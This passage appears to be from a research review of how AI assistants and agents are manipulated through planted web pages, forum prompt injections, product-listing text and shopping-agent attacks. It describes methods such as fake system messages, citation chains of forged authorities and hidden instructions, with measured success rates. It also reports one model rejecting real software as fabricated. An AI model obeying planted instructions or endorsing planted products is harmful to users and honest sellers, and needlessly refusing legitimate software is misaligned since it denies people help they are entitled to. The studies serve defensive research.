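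10a Labs (2026) also found a low figure using a different method. In *When Agents Talk*, it collected 228,684 posts from the first seventeen days and grouped those with more than 50 comments by meaning rather than by keyword. Just over 180 of the 4,943 grouped posts, or about 4%, were about cryptocurrency and trading. Posts with many comments may differ from the rest, so this isn't an estimate for the whole forum, but it is hard to reconcile with more than half of the forum's discussion being about crypto.

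Not every post about a token is an attempt to promote it. A warning about a scam, for example, contains the same keywords as the scam. The largest coordinated operation that Zhang and colleagues found was barely addressed to readers. Accounts with 136 different names posted the same line of code, a request to mint (create) CLAW tokens, 2,411 times. The posts were presumably claims on new tokens, counted by an outside program. Such an operation can be profitable without anyone believing or repeating what the posts say.

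Posts with crypto keywords had an average score of 34.3, against 96.3 for other posts, but the scores are too unreliable to show that agents disliked promotion. The four highest-scoring posts had nearly 2.8 million points between them. If none of the four contained a crypto keyword, they contributed about 45 of the 96.3 points, and excluding them would shrink the gap from 62 points to about 17. The top post had 730,718 points, or 27 for every agent in the dataset. One agent had published code that exploited a flaw in the voting system by sending 50 votes at once, so some of these points may not represent separate voters.

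### Thousands of posts in a minute

10a Labs also found injections designed to get votes. On 31 January 2026, two accounts, Hackerclaw and thehackerman, published 1,884 copies of a cheerful greeting. Each copy included text that imitated a hidden system message, with commands to upvote the posts and follow the accounts. More than a thousand copies appeared within one minute.

The same accounts ran a second campaign that day, making 5,295 posts that offered to trade votes, 4,999 of them in one minute. 10a Labs describes no injection in this campaign. The two campaigns made up 3% of all posts in the dataset, and a single person probably ran both. A count of injected posts on Moltbook can therefore depend heavily on what one person did on one afternoon. After these campaigns, the forum introduced a test to verify that posters were agents, but according to 10a Labs, people can get around it.

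Votes and followers have no cash value in themselves, but they can put an account in front of more agents, and an account with a large following could later promote a token or a link. 10a Labs also found posts that could make money more directly, including links to cryptocurrency scams from 112 accounts. It didn't measure whether any agent voted, followed, clicked or paid as a result.

It is also unclear how many of the posts came from AI agents. People can post through the forum's programming interface under an agent's name, and 10a Labs cites an estimate that humans may influence a majority of active accounts. Even a genuine agent follows files in which its owner has described its personality, beliefs and rules for posting. Zhang and colleagues found that activity peaked during American and European working hours, although software can run at any hour.

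10a Labs argues that authorship makes little difference to security, since a malicious instruction is equally dangerous to the agents that read it no matter who wrote it. That is reasonable for the fake system messages, but authorship matters a good deal for endorsements. An agent might praise a token because its owner told it to, which is advertising by the operator, or because a stranger's post persuaded it, which is manipulation by an outsider. The resulting posts could be identical, and neither study had access to the instructions or reading history that would distinguish them.

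### Attempts are common, but nobody has counted the results

The surveys can't be combined into one rate, because Microsoft counted distinct prompts, Khodayari and colleagues counted injections and hosts, and the Moltbook studies counted posts. Researchers have found promotional attempts everywhere they have looked. Hidden instructions are very rare on the web as a whole, but open requests to models appear on about one popular site in a hundred. Promotion was a much more common aim than theft in the one large web survey that counted both.

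All of these counts probably miss the attempts that most resemble normal writing. Researchers can search a billion pages for an order to ignore previous instructions, but a false review of a water filter looks like any other review. None of these searches would have found Germain's article, since it contained no instructions for an AI. The counts measure how often people use recognisable instructions, and may be a poor guide to how often they plant evidence.

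No survey measured how often a real user received a different recommendation because of an outsider, or how much the outsider earned. Khodayari and colleagues, Zscaler, and Chen, Chen and Karray tested real injections or requests using their own agents and prompts. Germain changed the answers of real products, but on a question that almost nobody would otherwise ask. The wallet in Zscaler's report is the closest thing to a record of income, and it shows no payment of the amount requested.

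The companies that run the assistants could fill much of this gap. An operator could find accounts where a company's button has left a note in memory, take the questions those users later asked, and generate each answer with and without the note. Comparing the answers would show how many recommendations the note had changed. Microsoft is well placed to do this because it runs Copilot and knows what the prompts look like, but its report includes no such comparison.

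## Experiments with planted search results

In June 2026, Chen and colleagues tested whether planted pages change an agent's answers. In their experiment, SearchGEO, they put a false page into the agent's search results, asked a question and read the recommendation, using 13 different backends. SearchGEO measures endorsement, whereas much earlier work on GEO measured whether a model cited a page or ranked a product higher.

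### An invented supplement and six ways to promote it

Chen and colleagues wrote 44 questions, 11 each on health, finance, law and consumer technology. All of them leave room for a company to sell something, such as a supplement for type 2 diabetes or a VPN service. For each question the researchers invented something for the attacker to promote. They named the diabetes supplement GlucoBalance Pro, and the attacker's aim was to have it presented as clinically proven. One run goes as follows:

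1. The agent reads the question and decides what to search for.
2. A program standing in for the search engine returns up to ten results saved from a real Google search, with the attacker's pages in place of the first one or the first three.
3. The agent can search again. Searches close to the original question return the attacker's pages again, while searches on other matters go to the live web, where the attacker has published nothing.
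4. Another model, acting as judge, reads the final answer and decides whether it recommends the attacker's product.

The judge counts a hedged recommendation as a success for the attacker. An answer that suggests GlucoBalance Pro but advises asking a doctor first still directs the reader to an invented product.

Each backend answered every question once with clean results and once under each of six attacks, for a total of 264 attacked answers per backend. After the researchers corrected one mistake by the judge, none of the 572 clean answers endorsed an attacker's target, so the endorsements in the attacked runs can be attributed to the planted pages.

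| What the attacker plants | Success, average of 13 backends | Success on Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden page text that orders the agent to recommend the product | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| A search summary that praises the product, above a page that never mentions it | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Hidden page text that states a false finding about the product | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| One page with forged authority, such as a fake medical journal | 14.2% | 27.3% |
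| Three pages of different kinds that appear to agree independently | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| A chain: an authority, a review that cites it, and a forum post that cites both | 37.2% | 65.9% |

Hidden orders hardly ever worked. On Gemini 3 Flash, the hidden false finding succeeded on eight of 44 questions and the hidden order on one, although the two sat in the same places on the page and differed only in wording. Gemini 3 Flash accounts for more than half of the hidden false finding's successes, so its advantage over hidden orders is not a general result. The advantage of visible false evidence over both is much clearer. The web surveys mostly searched for orders, so they may have been counting the method that works least well on current models.

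The bottom two rows involve three planted pages and the others only one, so differences between the two groups could come from the type of attack or the amount of planted material.

### Different sources persuade, copies do not

To separate the two, Chen and colleagues varied the number of planted pages in tests of Gemini 3 Flash. One page from the set of agreeing sources succeeded 39% of the time, two 55% and three 77%. Repeating the same authority page two or three times added almost nothing. Every extra page displaced a real search result in both tests, so the loss of real results can't explain the rise with agreeing sources.

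The pages' position in the list made no clear difference. Three agreeing pages succeeded in 77.3% of cases at the top, 63.6% in the middle and 76.7% at the bottom, a spread that chance could easily produce. With 44 questions, each one is worth 2.3 percentage points. In the main experiment, three agreeing pages at the top had succeeded in 72.7% of cases, so differences of a few points between these figures mean little.

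The agent's rule of trusting three independent sources over three copies of one is sensible, but it fails because one attacker can write a news article, a forum thread and an institutional report in an afternoon. All three pages in the citation chain lead back to a single claim, so a reader who followed the citations would find no independent support. The chain still did at least as well as apparent agreement on all ten backends from outside the Gemini family, and on DeepSeek V4 Flash it did far better (61.4% against 34.1%). Chen and colleagues infer that most models are more likely to recommend an unfamiliar product when an authority backs the agreement.

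### From 0.0% to 31.4%

Across all six attacks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never endorsed the attacker's product. GPT-5.4 mini did so twice in 264 answers (0.8%) and Gemini 3 Flash 83 times (31.4%). The average was 13.4%. Claude's zero for the citation chain is based on 44 questions, and a true rate of up to about 7% could still produce no endorsements in a sample of that size.

Models from the same company differed a good deal. Claude Haiku 4.5, which is smaller and cheaper than Sonnet, endorsed the target in 12.5% of cases. Chen and colleagues worry that people using cheaper models can't tell that those models are easier to mislead. However, eighteen attacks that worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on the smaller Gemini 3 Flash.

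The models with low endorsement rates had them for different reasons. Claude Sonnet often flagged some of the results as looking coordinated and based its answer on the others. GPT-5.4 mini usually searched only once, which suggests that it relied on what it had learned in training about VPNs or index funds. DeepSeek V4 Pro searched nearly five times per question, more than any other backend, and still endorsed the target in 9.1% of cases.

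The citation chain's success rate also varied by subject, averaging 65.7% on consumer technology questions and 18.2% on finance questions across the backends. The models were probably trained on so much standard advice about retirement savings that they are less likely to recommend a new fund, but the experiment didn't test this.

GPT-5.4 mini drafted the planted pages, judged the answers and was also one of the 13 models tested. To check for bias, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 write new versions of some planted pages, which changed at most one of GPT-5.4 mini's 308 results. Claude Opus also judged a sample of GPT-5.4 mini's answers again and agreed every time. That agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because GPT-5.4 mini made only two endorsements in the main experiment. Lenient judging would mostly affect GPT-5.4 mini's own place in the ranking and wouldn't explain the gap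 between Claude Sonnet and Gemini.

### Answers that moved part of the way

An answer can help the attacker without recommending the product, for instance by neutrally mentioning GlucoBalance Pro as something some patients discuss. Chen and colleagues therefore had the judge score each answer from 0 to 1, where 0 means the answer matches a reference answer based on authoritative sources and 1 means the attacker's claims have replaced it. They then subtracted the score of the same backend's clean answer. If the score had risen by 0.3 or more and the answer did not endorse the product, they called it a silent shift.

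Silent shifts occurred in 15.0% of the citation-chain cases that had failed by the main measure, but some of these were probably noise. Hidden orders, which had almost no effect, also produced silent shifts in 2.5% of their failed cases, most likely because the same model's answers vary between runs. The citation chain itself may therefore account for closer to 12 percentage points. By the same reasoning, Claude Sonnet's eight silent shifts in 264 answers (3.0%) are weak evidence that anything influenced it. Claude Haiku had 24, of which 14 were in finance, the subject where outright endorsements were rarest.

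An outside judge that was given only the question and the answer, and not told of any attack, rated the credibility of answers endorsing the target at 0.39 out of 1 on average, compared with 0.79 for the other answers. On the technology questions, the backends rated their own endorsing answers at 0.61, about twice the 0.30 that the outside judge gave the same answers. Having an assistant review its own draft is therefore a poor safeguard against planted evidence.

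### Refusing real software and installing invented software

A *skill* is an add-on that gives an agent new instructions or tools. An assistant asked which skill to use may reply with a command that installs one, and an invented skill could contain anything. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini to recommend OpenClaw skills for ten high-stakes situations, such as booking travel or running a payroll. OpenClaw is the agent software that many Moltbook agents run on.

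With clean search results, GPT-5.4 mini gave a sensible answer all ten times. Claude never gave a useful answer, and in eight of the ten cases it rejected OpenClaw or its skills as fabricated or unsafe, although the software is real. The researchers then planted three pages that agreed with each other about a skill that didn't exist. In every trial, Claude rejected the skill, while GPT-5.4 mini accepted it and gave the exact installation command.

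The pattern held for the other attacks. In 26 OpenClaw cases, GPT-5.4 mini endorsed the invented skill every time, the larger GPT-5.5 did so 25 times and Claude never did. The pattern also held on two other platforms for agent skills, where GPT-5.4 mini accepted 11 of 12 invented skills.

The same GPT-5.4 mini had endorsed the attacker's target only twice in 264 answers about supplements, funds, VPNs and legal services. The most likely explanation is that the model tends to answer from memory. It can recall established VPN companies, so an unknown one has to compete with them, but its training data probably contained little or nothing about add-ons for software this new. The planted pages would then have no competition, like the BBC journalist's article on hot dogs. Chen and colleagues didn't vary how well known the software was, so this explanation remains a guess.

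Claude's refusals seem to depend on what is at stake. When the researchers changed four of the situations so that the skill would only read information, reporting flight prices, for instance, instead of buying tickets, Claude stopped rejecting OpenClaw, but it still gave no useful answer in three of them. The samples are small, but they show that an assistant can resist every attack in a test and still turn people away from legitimate software.

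### A test in which extra publishers hardly mattered

Boots (2026), in *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, ran a narrower test of apparent agreement and found no supported effect. An agent running on the small open model Qwen3-4B had to write a short brief about a fictional event or about supplies. It received three reports that all rested on the same unsupported claim and came either from one publisher or from several. Boots counted how often the agent declared the claim verified.

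It did so in 45 of 60 cases (75.0%) with one publisher and in 47 of 60 (78.3%) with several, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Three copies of one report also gave 75.0%, which fits SearchGEO's finding that copies add nothing. The results appear to conflict on the effect of several sources, which SearchGEO found raised success on Gemini 3 Flash from 39% to 77%.

Baseline error explains some of the gap between Boots and SearchGEO. In Boots, the agent wrongly verified the claim in every event brief even with a single publisher, so adding publishers couldn't raise the error rate. Only the 30 supply briefs left room for an increase, and there the rate rose from 50.0% to 56.7%. But this ceiling can't explain the whole gap. Boots reports a confidence interval of 0 to 8.3 points for the overall difference. Since the event briefs contributed nothing, that corresponds to at most about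 17 points for the supply briefs, well short of the 38 points in SearchGEO.

The difference in what the two experiments changed is probably more important. Boots kept the number of reports at three and varied only who had published them, and the agent could see where each report's information came from. SearchGEO added new pages, each with its own author, style and apparent evidence, and nothing on them revealed a common origin. More pages that look like separate evidence may persuade an agent even if more publisher names do not.

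The models and tasks also differ. The small model in Boots marked three quarters of unsupported claims as verified, so it wasn't weighing sources carefully enough for the number of publishers to matter. It was also filling in a brief from reports it was given, including an assessment by another agent whose job was to check, whereas Gemini 3 Flash was choosing among products on the open web and could keep searching. Boots warns against reading the result as resistance to social pressure, and a 75% baseline is alarming in itself. Nobody has yet run Boots's comparison on the backends in SearchGEO, which would show how much the model matters.

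### The same models in other experiments

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not repeat its perfect record in a different test. Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, took real search results for 225 products, replaced the main brand in the top three pages with an invented one and left the rest of the text unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the invented brand in 49.8% of cases. Gemini 3 Flash, the most easily misled backend in SearchGEO, did so in 13.3%, the lowest rate of the 12 models.

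At least two differences between the studies could have reversed the order. Luo and Chen gave the models a fixed set of pages and no chance to search again, while Claude had made at least two searches in 95.5% of its SearchGEO cases. Luo and Chen's pages were also genuine reviews with one name changed, so they had few of the oddities that Claude noticed in SearchGEO's fabricated pages. A side experiment supports this second explanation. When they replaced whole pages with invented reviews, 11 of the 12 models became easier to fool, all except Claude Sonnet 4.6.

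Familiarity with the market mattered here as well. Averaged over the models, the invented brand appeared in 81.7% of restaurant recommendations but only 22.8% of those for phones and computers. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 100% and 20%. Like most people, a model can name the leading phone makers, but few people know every restaurant in a city.

Luo and Chen did find an effect of rank. A single altered page in first place fooled the two most vulnerable models 27% of the time, but in any lower position the average success rate was 1% to 4%. SearchGEO's rank test used three pages at a time, and three pages that agree may stand out even low in a list of ten, where a single page is outnumbered.

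Bi, Wang and colleagues tested newer models in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (September 2026). They invented 154 brands in eight product categories, including sunscreen and children's shoes, and mixed pages about them into a collection of 72,039 real pages. They kept the false claim about each brand the same but presented it more convincingly at each level. At the lowest level, a page just asserted the claim. At the next, the claim appeared in a plausible guide or ranking, and at the highest, it came with ratings, certificates and user feedback spread over several pages. The agents saw only titles, addresses and dates until they chose to open a page. The table shows the share of cases in which the agent endorsed an invented brand after coming across it.

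| Backend | Bare claim | Claim inside a guide or ranking | Claim with apparent corroboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 38.6% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 47.6% | 46.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5% | 32.3% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.6% | 45.2% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 59.7% | 59.3% | 69.4% |

Judging by the percentages, each cell covers roughly 60 cases, so most differences along a row could be due to chance, but the rise for Claude Opus 4.8 is large enough to take seriously. All the models scored well above the zero that an older Claude scored in SearchGEO. The conditions were harder here, so the comparison doesn't show that newer models are worse. Each category contained between 16 and 22 invented brands with about five pages each, so one search could return several of them. The scoring rules also counted a phrase as weak as "worth considering" as an endorsement.

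Only about 2% of runs with the standard prompt included a search to verify the brand and then a look at a new page that the attacker hadn't written. Bi and colleagues found that repeating words such as "official" and "certified" in their early pages often prompted extra checking, so they toned the language down. An attacker who can test pages against a public assistant can learn the same thing.

Results are mixed on whether reasoning at length before answering makes a model less likely to endorse a planted product. In tests by Bi and colleagues, turning reasoning on lowered the endorsement rate of Qwen3.8-27B from 50.3% to 34.2%. In tests by Luo and Chen, it raised the rate of the smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 18 percentage points. The obvious difference is that the first model could search for more evidence, while the second could only reason further about the pages it had, which tended to lead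 it to endorse the invented brand.

*SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025), an older benchmark, shows that a model's susceptibility to planted pages depends heavily on the harness. It added one unreliable page after five real results in 300 test cases, which covered advertising, misinformation, bias, harmful advice and injected instructions. GPT-4.1 mini did what the page's author wanted in 90.5% of cases when the harness gave it a single set of results, 77.8% when it could run its own searches, and 57.4% when the harness split the question into parts and searched for each.

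Almost all of the last improvement on injected instructions came from that third harness, where their success rate fell from 79.4% to 9.4%. Misinformation still succeeded 77.2% of the time. The lowest attack success rate in the benchmark was 4.6%, against Claude Sonnet 4.5 running its own searches.

More searching helped even the weak model, GPT-4.1 mini, which tended to stop searching too early on its own. When Dong and colleagues forced it to search nine times, its rate fell from about 74% to 36.7%. Their percentages are high partly because they kept only test cases that had already worked on another small model. They describe the figures as a measure of susceptibility, not of how often real assistants fail.

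### Getting the page into the results

All of these percentages assume that the assistant can find the attacker's page. Chen and colleagues ensured that the first search in every attacked run returned it. Their planted pages also faced weakened competition, because about 30% of the saved real results had only a short summary instead of the full text. To estimate real-world success, their rates must be multiplied by the chance that an assistant retrieves the planted pages. If three agreeing pages turn up for one question in 25 and then succeed at the average rate of 24.8%, the product's share of recommendations rises by about one percentage point. A one-point rise earned the water filter seller in the earlier example $4,000 a month.

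Planting text where assistants will read it may be easier than it sounds, because anyone can write on many of the pages they use. In 52.4% of the searches that Luo and Chen collected, the top result was a forum, blog or other user-written page. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) show in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* that an attacker may not need their own page. Research agents kept returning to the same Reddit and Wikipedia pages for different questions on a topic. Adding as few as 13 words to one such page could get the text retrieved in 57% to 76% of runs and cited in 38% to 51% of the finished reports.

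Businesses already sell this kind of placement. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHunter*, ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a Chinese GEO agency and used the accounts that published them to trace a network of 3,755 accounts on three platforms. They then asked nine assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Baidu's Wenxin, the shopping questions that the network's articles target. Between 4.5% and 20% of the cited pages that they could retrieve came from the network. The lower figure counts only pages by known network accounts. The upper figure includes any page that names the client, and some of those will be genuine coverage.

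In one case, Wenxin used the network's wording when asked to rank road bikes, twice describing a hierarchy of "one king and four queens" with one of the network's client brands as king. Of the 98 references behind its answers, 51 had the brand or the hierarchy in their titles. The network had published 1,185 articles naming that brand since June 2024.

Tang and colleagues also report that eight of the assistants named the network's clients in 52% of answers, compared with 68% for the leading brand in each category. This is an association and does not show that the articles caused the assistants to name these little-known companies. The researchers chose clients with long-running campaigns, and a company that can pay for months of articles may also advertise elsewhere and have real customers who write about it. A better comparison would be with similar companies that did not pay for articles.

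An invented product avoids this problem because it has no customers or reputation. In March 2026 a Chinese consumer-rights broadcast reported on a nonexistent fitness tracker called Apollo-9, promoted on the web with fake expert reviews, rankings and testimonials. Bi and colleagues recount that several chatbots then listed it among their top choices, though accounts differ on whether this took hours or days. The broadcast covered only one product and would not have shown a failed attempt, but the assistants were real and someone had to get the pages into their search results.

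## Experiments with product text, rankings and shopping agents

A marketplace seller usually controls much less text than an attacker who can publish several fake websites. The seller writes its own listing, runs its own web page and can perhaps get a few reviews posted. Since 2023 researchers have tested how much such text can change what an assistant recommends, but their success rates don't all measure the same thing.

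Suppose the water filter seller edits its product page. Fern's search may then *retrieve* the page, adding it to the texts the model reads. Fern may *rank* the filter first in a list of products, or *endorse* it by advising followers to buy it. Each can happen without the next. Fern could read the page and leave the filter out, or put the filter first in a list sorted by price but warn against buying it. Fern could also cite the page to explain how filters work and then recommend a rival's filter, so a citation isn't an endorsement.

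### Two early studies of citations and rankings

Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) introduced the term generative engine optimization in *GEO*. They gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for each question and had it write an answer with citations. They then had a language model rewrite one of the five pages in one of nine ways, for example by adding quotations. They scored the page by the share of the answer's words in sentences that cited it, giving more weight to sentences near the top.

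An unedited page scored 19.3 on average, close to the 20 that five equal sources would each get. Adding quotations raised the score to 27.2, an increase of 41%, and adding statistics raised it to 25.2. Stuffing the page with words from the question, an old search-engine trick, lowered it to 17.7. On Perplexity, a commercial product, quotations raised the score from 24.1 to 29.1.

This measures citation, so a page would score just as well if the answer quoted it to disagree. About 80% of the questions asked for information, not for something to buy. The researchers call the method non-adversarial, but it can plant false evidence if a seller's model makes up a number. In one of their examples, the rewriting model inserted "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement" into an article about work.

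Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, tested whether text added to a product's listing could raise its rank in a model's recommendations. They gave the open model Llama 2 a catalogue of ten invented coffee machines and asked for an affordable one. The model almost never listed the $199 machine they wanted to promote. An algorithm added a row of asterisks to that machine's listing, then repeatedly swapped single tokens to find swaps that made the model more likely to list it first. After 100 rounds, the machine came first. In the published example, the model also called it relatively inexpensive, although the catalogue included a French press for $29.

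The trick was fragile. When the researchers shuffled the catalogue, text tuned to one fixed order improved the target's rank in only about 40% of runs. For an $89 machine that usually came second, gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Shuffling the catalogue during the tuning solved most of this problem. But the algorithm needs the model's internal numbers, which sellers don't have for ChatGPT or Gemini, and it leaves gibberish in the listing. (Similar strings have sometimes worked on closed models too.)

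Later attacks use readable text and don't require access to the model's internal numbers. *SCI-Defense* (2026) repeated one called CORE, in which a language model writes an argument or a review for the target and revises it up to five times. The target, always the last of about ten candidates, reached the top three in 16.5% of queries without the attack, 47.0% with an argument and 66.7% with a review. GPT-4o mini both wrote the text and did the ranking, so the attacker had tuned the text on the same model that later ranked it. A seller who can query a public assistant could do something similar, but the text might stop working when the assistant is updated.

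### Attacks on live assistants

In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) filled one web domain with 50 pages about invented cameras, books and news sites, and hid instructions in tiny white text on some pages. They then asked Bing Copilot and Perplexity for recommendations. They scored recommendations separately from citations because the assistants often cited every page in a summary before choosing one.

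A hidden instruction made Bing 2.5 times as likely to recommend one invented camera as a comparable rival. Bing had always recommended both before the attack, so the attacker gained only by getting the rival recommended less often. When invented cameras competed with real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm, hidden instructions raised the invented cameras' recommendation rate from 34.0% to 59.4%, slightly above the real cameras' 57.9%. Manipulating the description of a plugin, an outside service that a model can call, made GPT-4 or Claude 3 up to 7.2 times as likely to pick it over a comparable one.

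An instruction on one page could also promote a different page. Bing followed such instructions at most 25% of the time, compared with at least 95% when the instruction was on the promoted page. But in 80% of the successes, Bing's answer didn't mention the page that contained the instruction, which would make it hard to prove who was responsible.

The invented products were too obscure to turn up in ordinary searches, so the researchers told the assistants to look on their domain. One test did not need this instruction because it used the GitHub page of the researchers' laboratory, which already ranked well. The researchers added a footnote to the page saying that GitHub was the only reliable source about the laboratory, and GPT-4o and Perplexity repeated the claim when simply asked about the laboratory. The assistants found the page through their own searches and endorsed GitHub, but few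 other pages cover a university laboratory, so the footnote had few competing sources.

Newer models are much better at ignoring hidden instructions on web pages, which worked in only 0.3% of SearchGEO's cases. Another 2024 finding may hold for longer because it doesn't depend on instructions. When the user asked for the best camera and the planted text called the attacker's camera the best to buy, 36% of answers mentioned only that camera, compared with at most 9% when the text's wording didn't match the request.

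### The sellers' dilemma

Nestaas and colleagues had the assistants choose among four competing listings and varied how many contained planted text. An honest seller did better by adding planted text, however many rivals already used it. But as more sellers did so, every seller's recommendation rate fell below where it had started. Claude 3 Opus, running inside Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when several listings contained planted text.

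This is a form of the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each party gains by acting selfishly and all of them end up worse off. The following numbers are invented to illustrate it. Two filter makers, A and B, compete for 10,000 questions a month, and each recommendation earns 80 cents on average. An attack costs $400 a month. If both are honest, the assistant recommends each filter 5,000 times. If one attacks, it gets 8,000 of the recommendations. If both attack, the assistant refuses to answer four questions in ten, and each gets 3,000. Their monthly profits are:

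| | B is honest | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A is honest | A $4,000, B $4,000 | A $1,600, B $6,000 |
| A attacks | A $6,000, B $1,600 | A $2,000, B $2,000 |

A earns more by attacking, whether or not B attacks. If B is honest, A earns $6,000 by attacking and $4,000 by staying honest. If B attacks, A earns $2,000 by attacking and $1,600 by staying honest. B has the same payoffs, so both attack and each earns $2,000, half of the $4,000 it would have earned if both had stayed honest.

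Most of that loss comes from the assistant's refusals. If it kept recommending one filter or the other, two attackers would earn $3,600 each and lose only the cost of attacking. Aggarwal and colleagues found a result closer to this when they optimised all five pages for a question at once. When every page added citations, the page Google ranked fifth gained 115.1% in visibility and the top page lost 30.3%. The shares of an answer always add up to the same total, so some pages gain what others lose. A seller whose product the assistant would otherwise ignore may therefore prefer a market in which everyone attacks, so the dilemma doesn't apply to that seller.

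Sellers compete month after month, so the fear of retaliation might keep them honest. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (2025) models this as an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the example above, suppose that one attack makes the other seller attack forever. Attacking gains $2,000 in the first month and loses $2,000 in every later month. A seller therefore earns at least as much by staying honest if it values next month's profit at least half as much as this month's, as most firms do. But sellers would also have to notice a rival's attack, which is hard when the text is hidden and the recommendations are private, and a newcomer could start attacking at any time.

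The same paper concludes that capping the success rate of attacks does little to reduce the incentive to launch them. In the example, an attack on an honest rival that worked only a quarter of the time would still bring in an extra $600 on average for its $400 cost. Weaker attacks would also do less damage when everyone used them, so the threat of retaliation would deter attackers less.

### What one sentence is worth

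A seller can also use ordinary sales language. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured its effect in money. They showed a model two products with the same price, rating and specifications, added a sentence to one and asked which it would recommend. Then they raised the price of the product with the sentence until the model chose it only half the time, and took the price increase as the sentence's value. They ran 113,472 trials on seven models and balanced the order of the products throughout.

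At equal prices, GPT-4o almost always chose the product with the extra sentence, whether that sentence was a boast about 10,000 customers or a neutral fact. But the boast was worth 12.9% of the price, or about $17 on a $130 item, while the neutral fact was worth only 2.0%. Counting choices alone would not have revealed this difference. The table shows what five sentences were worth on headphones, as a percentage of the price.

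| Sentence in the listing | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A popular choice." | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6 | 0 | 0.0 |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 12.9 | 1.8 | 13.4 |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8 | 1.6 | 14.0 |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." (The rival's listing said that 1 in 10 returns it.) | 22.3 | 7.6 | 0.0 |

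A low number can mean that the model is very sensitive to price. Claude Sonnet favoured the expert-recommended headphones at equal prices but stopped choosing them after a small price increase. Amazon's Nova Micro was so insensitive to price that it kept choosing products with some of these sentences at more than twice the rival's price. Each figure is based on only six pairs of products, and rephrasing the request changed some values by up to eight points.

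The recommendation from audio experts was worth only 1.9% on a coffee machine, so the experts' relevance did affect GPT-4o's response. However, GPT-4o had no way to check that the experts existed. The researchers treated every sentence as true, but a seller could write a false one just as easily, and nothing on the product card would have shown that it was false.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, measured purchases. Their agents looked at a screenshot of eight products and put one in the basket, while the researchers randomly varied positions, prices, ratings and labels. For a product that an agent would otherwise buy 10% of the time, the estimated effects were:

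| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| A "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| A rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| The platform's "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

The rating matters most for manipulation, because a seller could plausibly gain a tenth of a star by buying fake reviews. A warning that only a few items were left had little or no positive effect here either.

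Position also mattered, but differently for each model. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude Sonnet 4 about five times as likely to buy it. GPT-4.1 favored the left column. The preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the bottom row, while the final version favored the top row. Instructing the agents to ignore position barely reduced these effects. But the platform decides where a product appears, so a seller usually has to pay for a better position and accept the "Sponsored" label that comes with it.

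Allouah and colleagues also had a model rewrite one seller's product description, using competitors' sales figures but without inventing features. The seller's share of sales rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on which model was buying. Three quarters of the 24 combinations of product and buyer showed no significant change. The largest gain was 23.6 points, for a phone cover. A seller can't count on a single rewrite to raise sales, but can easily try several.

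Repeated trials seem to help sellers. *E-GEO* (2025) let an optimiser search for ways to rewrite product listings and found one strategy that worked on all five engines it tested. When the engine's prompt contained a clause about flagging questionable content, overt manipulation carried a penalty and the optimiser moved towards normal-looking prose. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) reports that rewriting pages to suit an engine's preferences beat adversarial strategies without making the answers less useful. Honest sellers can benefit from this approach, but dishonest sellers can write false claims in the same style.

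### Planted reviews and signed payments

Buying agents can also encounter explicit instructions in product listings. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to make their purchases safe through signed records of what the user wants, what is in the basket and what the user agrees to pay. Nobody can alter an order after the user has approved it. *Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta, 2026) tested whether an attacker could interfere before that approval.

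Researchers built a shopping system to the protocol's specification on Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. A dishonest merchant's product description contained an instruction to rank its product first. The agent did so in all ten trials, even though the product clearly contradicted the user's request in six of them. Without the instruction, no unexpected product came first. The signatures remained valid because they prove only what the user approved, not why the agent suggested it.

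The experiment ran only ten trials of one request, and a true success rate of 74% would still produce ten successes about one time in twenty. It measured ranking, and a person still had to approve the basket and might have noticed the wrong shoes. According to Mao and colleagues, AP2 had no widely adopted implementation in early 2026, so the result is a warning about a design rather than about shops already in use.

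Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, ran a larger test that measured the agents' actions. Two browser agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, shopped on a working copy of an online store, each tested with both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attacker could write only what ordinary participants can, such as reviews, ratings and seller descriptions. Average attack success rates ranged from 41.67% for NanoBrowser on GPT-5 to 68.59% for NanoBrowser on Gemini. These averages include attempts to leak personal data or cancel orders, which are unrelated to endorsement.

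In attacks meant to induce a purchase, BrowserUse bought the promoted product in 70.8% of runs and NanoBrowser in 79.2% when it was the type of product the user wanted. The rates fell to about 30% when it was a different type. Most of the successful attacks did not disrupt the user's task, so they mainly harmed rival sellers.

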